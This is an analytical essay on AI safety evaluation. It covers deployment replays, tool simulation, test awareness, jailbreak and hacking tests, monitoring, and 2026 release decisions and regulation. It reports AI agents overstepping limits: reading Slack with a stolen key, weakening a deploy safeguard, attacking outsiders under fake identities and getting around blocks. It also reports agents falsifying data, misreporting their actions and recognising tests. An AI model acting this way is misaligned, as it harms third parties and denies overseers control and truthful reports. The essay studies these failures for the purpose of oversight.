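Another argument for replays, besides accuracy, is that GPT-5.2 rarely took them for tests. Williams and colleagues gave the model transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of production conversations as tests, and OpenAI gives 5.1% for replayed ones. The figure was between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests, which were both public and private, included questions and coding tasks, and covered both ability and behaviour. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

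GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows a similar difference. It mentioned a test of its alignment in 0.018% of production conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. On every measure, replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A real forecast places the candidate model in another model's conversation, where the unfamiliar style could make it suspicious. Tasks with tools may also be harder to disguise. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one reply said that tool errors and unexpected file changes often trigger remarks about being tested, in real use as well as in replays. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in the model's reasoning on 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from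 several models. Low awareness in replayed chats therefore does not guarantee low awareness in agent tasks, and developers have to measure it again each time.

### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

An agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. It may involve hundreds of actions, and each depends on files, servers and websites that have since changed. The developer could connect the candidate model to the live systems, but the model could then leak a password or delete somebody's work during the test.

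Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to imitate the tools. When the candidate runs a command, this simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. On its own, the simulator was not convincing. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same session, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

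The team then gave the simulator four aids. It could read the original session and copy its results, including accidental failures such as a lost connection. It could run commands in an isolated copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could look up how real tools had responded in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services. Each aid the team tested helped on its own, and together they raised the figure to 49.5%.

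These replays drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used coding agents. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to its real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave somewhat more than GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, nearly all the misbehaviour was minor, and serious cases occurred in 0.01% of sessions for both models. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on which code it could change, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

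The 49.5% warrants caution. The judge was a language model, and the test was not independent because the team had adjusted the judge's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for that model's own replays, the figure was 42%. The original session is also less useful when the candidate acts differently from its predecessor. OpenAI's long-running model, which kept looking for ways around restrictions, would have departed from the original session in the cases that mattered most.

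Some of the conversations replayed for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also came from staff using an early version of the new model. Including them makes the replayed conversations more representative, but a developer can collect them only after a first, internal release.

### WildChat and outside testers

Outsiders cannot replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams's team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

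Forecasts from the WildChat replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for an outside tester to say with some confidence that one fault is far more common than another, but not that a new model is 30% better than the last.

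The collection is old and its conversations are simple. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The collection was a much poorer guide to faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as false reports of finished work. Even so, replaying it produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. A replay can therefore reveal a fault absent from the original conversations, because the fault comes from the candidate model.

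Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. When the team hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In a larger comparison with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. For replies that present uncertain information as certain, however, the error roughly tripled, presumably because the doubt appears only in the reasoning.

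Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor, the two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri stages elaborate temptations, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday requests. Both may reflect a general tendency to behave well. Sheahan and Carroll also raise the possibility that ordinary faults, such as invented facts, largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement indicates little about dangerous behaviour. Some of the models compared were OpenAI's, as were both GPT-5.4 and the second judge, o3, which gave almost the same ranking.

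### Rare disasters, new features and shared mistakes

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

The developer can find rare failures with fewer replays by oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for this when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose conversations about toxic chemicals make up 1% of traffic, and the failure occurs in one in 100,000 of them and nowhere else. Replaying 300,000 of these conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, with a hundredth of the replays that random sampling would need. The developer then multiplies the rate it finds by 1% to estimate the rate across all traffic. But it has to guess correctly where the failure will occur,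 which random sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

Replays are also only representative if people use the new model as they used the old one. If the candidate can control a web browser and its predecessor could not, no stored conversation will contain a request to book a flight. People who learned that GPT-5.2 could not handle long legal contracts stopped sending them, and may start again once they hear that its successor can. People who intend harm may also be missing from the sample, since they have reason to use temporary chats or opt out of sharing their data.

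Mistakes by the grader are harder to notice because the same grader is used to calculate both the forecast and the realised rate. If it misses half of all cases, the developer may forecast 10 per 100,000, observe 10 after release, and conclude that the method works, although the true rate was 20. Comparing forecasts with outcomes therefore tests the replay but not the grader, which people have to check by reading a sample of the replies.

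OpenAI has met several such problems. It suspects that removing personal details from conversations made the grader flag fabrication where there was none, perhaps more often for one model than for another. OpenAI also tested how much a monitor, which it also uses to grade the coding replays, depends on having the misbehaviour described in its instructions. The monitor recognised 97.6% of serious cases with the description. Without it, the monitor still rated 95% of them as at least moderately severe, but fewer than half as serious, and human reviewers mainly read the serious ones. Reviewers could therefore miss a new kind of misbehaviour in the replays even if the monitor flagged it.

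### Forecasts alongside attacks

Red teaming and other adversarial tests can show that a model is capable of a certain failure, but they give almost no idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it. A forecast estimates that rate, so the developer can estimate the consequences of a release. If it expects a false claim about a search in 2 of every 100,000 replies and the product sends ten million replies a day, that is 200 false claims a day. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, so the developer should ask whether it could accept 1,000 a day. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean about 4,200 a day.

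Such a number is of little use for judging the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. One success could be a catastrophe, the person responsible would be working hard to get past the safeguards, and last month's traffic may contain no similar conversation. The developer has to search for these failures with experts and automated attackers, and to search just as hard when a replay finds none.

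Results from each kind of test can also guide the other. If an attacker discovers that a model will fake a test result under pressure, the developer can write a grader for that behaviour and replay 200,000 ordinary sessions to see whether it happens without the pressure. An automated auditor can also take the few odd cases found in a replay and build harder versions of them to find out how far the model will go.

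## April to September 2026: models restricted, released and withheld

A developer has to make one release decision about a model even when a forecast and an adversarial test produce different results. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model with unusual hacking skills from the public, and in June it released a similar model with safeguards. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Less than four weeks later OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

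### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic decided in April that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to be put on general sale. It gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

A model that can find software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. A bank can use it to find and fix a flaw in its software, but a criminal who finds the flaw first can break in. A restricted release gives the bank a head start, but this helps only if someone fixes the flaw before attackers get a similar model.

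Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program never checks the length of a file name, and exploiting it would mean using that mistake to take over the computer. The review therefore gave stronger support to Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos from the public than to the expected benefit for defenders.

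Fixing the flaws was also slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but the gap is very large.

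On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. For example, they might redirect a request for attack code but let Fable 5 repair a spreadsheet formula.

The two releases required different evidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly had to know how dangerous the model was and whom it could trust. For Fable 5, much depended on how well the software sorted requests. If it detected 99% of requests for attack code, someone who tried 100 independent wordings would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The developer would also need to notice the 99 or so failed attempts and close the account.

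Restricting access protects against hostile users but not against a model that does something its user never wanted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the kind of trusted organisation that a developer would include in a restricted release, encountered this problem in July when it tested agents on hacking challenges with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without approval. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a planned attack. The attempted attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

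### How Astra met the Critical threshold

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

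OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal and standard tools, but didn't suggest where to look. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a similar exercise, it broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

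Public benchmarks were less useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore also built a version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of these challenges and found two previously unreported flaws. A smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 81.7% on the old set and 5.5% on the new one. The two sets are scored differently, with credit for partial progress on the old one, so contamination does not explain the whole drop in scores. Still, the old set alone would have made the two models look much closer in ability than they were.

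An outside company, Irregular, reached a slightly milder conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's browser result still stands, because one confirmed success shows that a model has an ability, even if it fails other tests, where the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

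### Who could use Astra

OpenAI could still release a model that reached the threshold if its internal advisory group and leadership judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In this case, they decided that the safeguards did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for security work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, whose abilities had drawn scrutiny from regulators. Anthropic had waited about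 two months before offering a model of that class to everyone, whereas OpenAI planned to wait only days.

OpenAI relied more on giving different users different versions of the service. Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to prove that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% for users with a vetted form of access called Daybreak Blue. Security teams need such proofs to decide which flaws to fix first. For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI could switch on a stricter setting that refused most requests with both defensive and offensive uses.

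### Hard cases, unfamiliar attackers and late tests

OpenAI also tested Astra's own behavior, since safeguards matter less if the model behaves well. Astra did as well as Sol or better on OpenAI's regular test of difficult conversations from production traffic. In another test, OpenAI used conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error, and counted how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors of both kinds. The first count is better evidence of general accuracy, because a developer could lower the second by training on the users' reports.

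OpenAI next tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it has learned to refuse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks and 91.5% of the hacking attacks, compared with 5.8% and 59.0% for Sol. The comparison is unfair to Sol because OpenAI had chosen prompts that worked on earlier models.

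The published figures combine familiar and held-out attackers in equal parts, so Astra's failure rate against held-out attackers was at most twice the combined rate. Astra failed to refuse 2.7% of the biology prompts, which means it failed on at most 5.4% of the held-out ones. For hacking, the limit is 17%, which is less reassuring. OpenAI also tested Astra against held-out attackers that adapted over many turns, and counted it as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

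Tests of the complete system, which adds filters and monitors to the model, gave conflicting results. Four private companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write exploits. OpenAI added safeguards against them. The outside tests alone would have made the system seem safer than it was. The companies were not necessarily careless, because OpenAI's searches could use Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders could not see.

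OpenAI's newest tests measured whether Astra respected limits on what it was allowed to do.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying it or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or warning stands in the way of the task | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise is extremely hard, but the answer is also stored outside the target | Attacking the place where it is stored | 55.4% | 0% |
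| Office work with unclear instructions and permissions | Unintended results, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it cannot have trained the model on them. It created the hacking test after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems while attempting similar exercises. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The improvement therefore carried over to a new situation, although the test covered only two planted targets.

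### 34 severe flags against 73

OpenAI used deployment simulation to estimate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work. Astra and Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, and a monitor rated the results. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or above. If the two models were equally prone to severe misbehaviour, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

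Some of the 34 cases would alarm an employer. When one user asked why notifications were arriving twice, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system. In another case, a user asked for an emergency change, and Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only code from the main branch into the live product. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, although most other kinds of fault became less common.

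The comparison could be wrong if Astra recognised the replays as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it did in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Even if Astra always behaved well in those replays, its rate of severe flags in the others would be only about 0.07%, or about half of Sol's. Test recognition could explain the whole difference only if Astra recognised more than half of the replays, mostly without mentioning it. When OpenAI removed every replay in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

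A harder problem is that the monitor may have missed more of Astra's faults, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, the two models would have equal rates of severe actions only if it caught 42% of Astra's. That is a big difference in detection, but OpenAI would need to have people read a sample of the actions themselves to check whether it exists.

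The replayed tasks also came only from OpenAI's staff, so, like the staff figures for GPT-5.6, they are weaker evidence about customers.

### What AISI and Apollo found

The most worrying evidence about Astra came from AISI rather than OpenAI. AISI tested whether Astra would stay within simulated hacking exercises or target outsiders, as agents had done in real incidents. In the simulation, the exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models imitated the tools and the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

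When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers, made useful contributions to gain their trust, and tried to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it acted out of scope in only 2 of 500 runs. In a set of runs likely to produce such behaviour, Astra always considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

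Astra frequently suspected that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it knew were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI could not yet tell how much this suspicion affected the attacks. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they took unauthorised actions, so believing that a target is fake does not make an agent safe.

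AISI published more about Astra on 28 September. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that Astra took unsanctioned attack actions more often than previous OpenAI models. It also quotes Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, as saying that Astra attacked some targets it had stated were real. This weakens the idea that Astra was only playing along with an obvious simulation. However, AISI separately tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no sabotage.

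Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm bad data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. When someone asked about its work after it had falsified data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

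Apollo nevertheless thought that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had little time to investigate.

The runs that Astra visibly recognised as tests could not alone explain the difference between Astra and Sol in the labelling task. If Astra had recognised half of the runs and always behaved well in them, its corrected rate would rise from 0.17% to 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. But Astra may have recognised many more without mentioning it, and the six artificial environments cover very little of what people ask an agent to do. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra does better than Sol on this task, but weak evidence about its honesty in general.

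### Monitoring Astra in use

OpenAI had tightened its internal controls before the launch. A version of Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and then went through a period of restricted use. Monitoring covered all of Astra's tool use and could alert a person able to stop it.

At launch, OpenAI extended a similar monitor to customers. It checks the conversation and the model's reasoning and actions for steps the user did not authorise, such as sending private data elsewhere. It can pause or end a conversation when it finds a serious problem. In some products, the user then sees an explanation and can decide whether to continue.

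The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action in advance. If an agent deletes a folder in two seconds and the monitor takes ten to detect the mistake, the monitor can only prevent later actions. Some developers use a connection to Astra that sends each request separately. OpenAI can check these requests individually but cannot link them as one task or automatically pause that task, so it may miss harm that builds up over many small steps.

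This layer could in principle catch the behaviour AISI had found, since an agent needs many steps to win a stranger's trust. OpenAI released a model with a known weakness and relied partly on monitoring to contain it. That decision is easier to defend for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, but OpenAI warned that the monitor could miss misbehaviour or act too late.

### Whether better scores mean better alignment

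OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the smartest and best-aligned model in the world. The alignment tests mainly compared Astra with Sol, so they could not show that it was better aligned than every other developer's models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, made the more modest claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

Some critics rejected this claim too. They accepted that Astra was safer in everyday work, but argued that a model can misbehave less in tests without being aligned, especially when, like Astra, it often recognises tests. Astra's perfect scores worried them more than a moderate improvement would have, because a model that never attacks a planted target may respect the limits of its task or may have learned that testers always watch such targets.

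Taken too far, this argument would mean that almost no test result could count in a model's favour, because a high rate of misbehaviour would show that the model is dangerous and a zero rate would show that it is hiding something. Astra's other results also do not fit a model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is unobserved. It tried to get around warnings in 19% of OpenAI's runs and attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation, even though it often suspected that the simulation was fake. But the critics were right that the zeros were weaker evidence than the launch page implied.

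On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment part of the system card. The new version explained which tests OpenAI had written after training and how the hacking test related to the Hugging Face incident. It also stated that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the remaining failures, test awareness and the limits of monitoring. The launch-day overview had reported the fall in severe flags without mentioning test awareness. OpenAI kept its claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but now described the results as "some evidence" that good behaviour carried over to new situations.

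On 22 September, OpenAI made further changes. It corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had run with the wrong settings, and reran several alignment tests in slightly updated versions. Sol's attack rate on the hacking test rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, and Astra's stayed at zero. None of these changes reversed a main finding, but they all came after customers had begun to use the model. A reader who compared a new model's updated score with Sol's old one could mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour.

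### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

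Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain said the new version did worse than Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond a request without checking with the user.

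These two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out one folder and it also empties a second. If the agent admits this, the user can try to repair the mistake, but if it reports only the first folder, the user won't know that anything else is missing. Persistence can make both faults more likely, because an agent that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle has more chances to exceed its permission and more to explain afterwards.

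OpenAI had reasons outside the test results to be cautious. It had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The week before the announcement, it had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the news but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for government-led regulation instead of more talk about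 slowing down. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

Jackson agreed that OpenAI was probably right to withhold the model, but thought it negligent to leave the decision to any private company. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users had responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the withholding as publicity, as others had with GPT-2 in 2019. But he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to such safety concerns, which makes that explanation less convincing.

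OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and work on the faults that had stopped the release. By late November outside researchers were using a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The release shows only that OpenAI judged the model good enough. To show that it had fixed the faults, OpenAI would need better scores on the two tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, though Barez's warning applies to those scores. It would also need results from tests of scope and honesty that it had not used while repairing the model.

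### When the evidence conflicts

These decisions suggest that, for dangerous abilities, a developer should usually act on the highest credible result rather than an average. Anthropic had reason to restrict Mythos Preview because of its skill at exploiting flaws, even if its practical gain in finding them was unclear. OpenAI was right to treat Astra as Critical after the browser attack, although Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets.

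Good behaviour is harder to establish, because a clean result covers only situations like the one tested. Astra never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's test but acted out of scope in 12% of AISI's runs that did not mention the internet. Both tests involved very hard hacking exercises and a forbidden shortcut, so comparing them can help show what affects the behaviour. The wording of the instructions clearly matters, since an explicit ban on internet access removed nearly all of the attacks in AISI's simulation. But wording cannot fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's test also left some limits unstated. A developer could change one feature of the tests at a time, such as the target, the instructions or how realistic the setting looks, until the results match.

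Agreement between tests can also mislead if the tests share a weakness. OpenAI's simulation and its monitoring of live use both rely on models that read Astra's reasoning, so they would tend to miss the same kinds of fault. Apollo and AISI used different scenarios, which could reveal faults OpenAI's tests missed. But if Astra recognised that it was being tested, that could have affected their results too, and Apollo was right to warn about this.

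Some faults also deserve more weight because they weaken the other layers. If a model misreports its actions, users cannot complain about problems they don't know about, and staff may approve work that was never done. A decline in honesty can therefore justify withholding a model that has improved at everything else.

In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol although tests had shown more severe misbehaviour than in GPT-5.5, on the grounds that the absolute rates were low. In September it withheld GPT-6.1 for doing worse than its predecessor on two tests. GPT-6.1's faults may have been larger, or the incidents between the two decisions may have made OpenAI stricter. Outsiders cannot tell which without published scores and a limit set in advance.

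GPT-6.1 was also comparatively easy to withhold because customers could keep using Astra, which did better on both tests. The choice would have been harder if the new version had reported its actions less accurately than Astra but had stopped attacking outsiders in AISI's simulation. OpenAI would then have had to decide which fault was worse, knowing that the model it was already selling had one of them.

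## Since 2025: legal duties and outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic largely made their own release decisions in 2026, but the European Union, three American states and the US federal government had begun to set terms for those decisions. Most of the new rules leave the decision to the developer but govern what it must test, publish and report, and how far outsiders can check its work.

### The EU Code of Practice

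The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that describes one way to do this. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of a model.

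Before release, a signatory must define measurable levels of risk and test the model against them. It must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. That margin must account for abilities the tests failed to bring out and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions listed in the appendices, which are available in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer can skip the outside tests if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early and found none who were qualified.

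By release day, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision to release the model, state what would undermine that justification, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The AI Office may therefore see most of the evidence only after the model is public.

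After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model. The Code's examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find faults. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update its report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents that its model led to or probably led to by these deadlines.

| Result of the incident | Days to file a first report |
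|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

Reportable harm includes harm to mental health, so a developer might have to report crises like those of the ChatGPT users in 2025. But the time limit for reporting starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors poorly will have fewer deadlines to meet.

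Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, and a developer can show compliance in other ways. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

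The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first choice, before it turns to its formal powers.

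### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a common template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York.

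| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

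These are mainly disclosure laws, and none requires a state's approval before release. Illinois requires a large developer to publish, before or at release, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also describe how it uses outsiders to assess risk, but the law does not require an outside test of each model.

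Illinois's duty to report incidents is narrower than the EU's. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the signed act, the flattering model behavior that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would not have been a reportable incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be reportable only if it injured someone or did catastrophic damage, or if the model had deceived its developer to escape control and so materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The engrossed version also covers models that only staff can use. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months.

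The annual audit is the main new requirement in Illinois. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work.

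The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own published framework. Suppose one company promises to test every model for 20 days but stops after 15, while another promises only "appropriate" testing and spends two days. The auditor can easily show that the first company broke its promise, although the second tested far less.

### Federal access and the September accord

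The federal government has relied on agreements with companies, backed by powers that Congress created for other purposes. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice. Companies have a strong reason to accept nominally voluntary requests after seeing a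 competitor lose its best models for 19 days.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government tests or what result would lead it to object.

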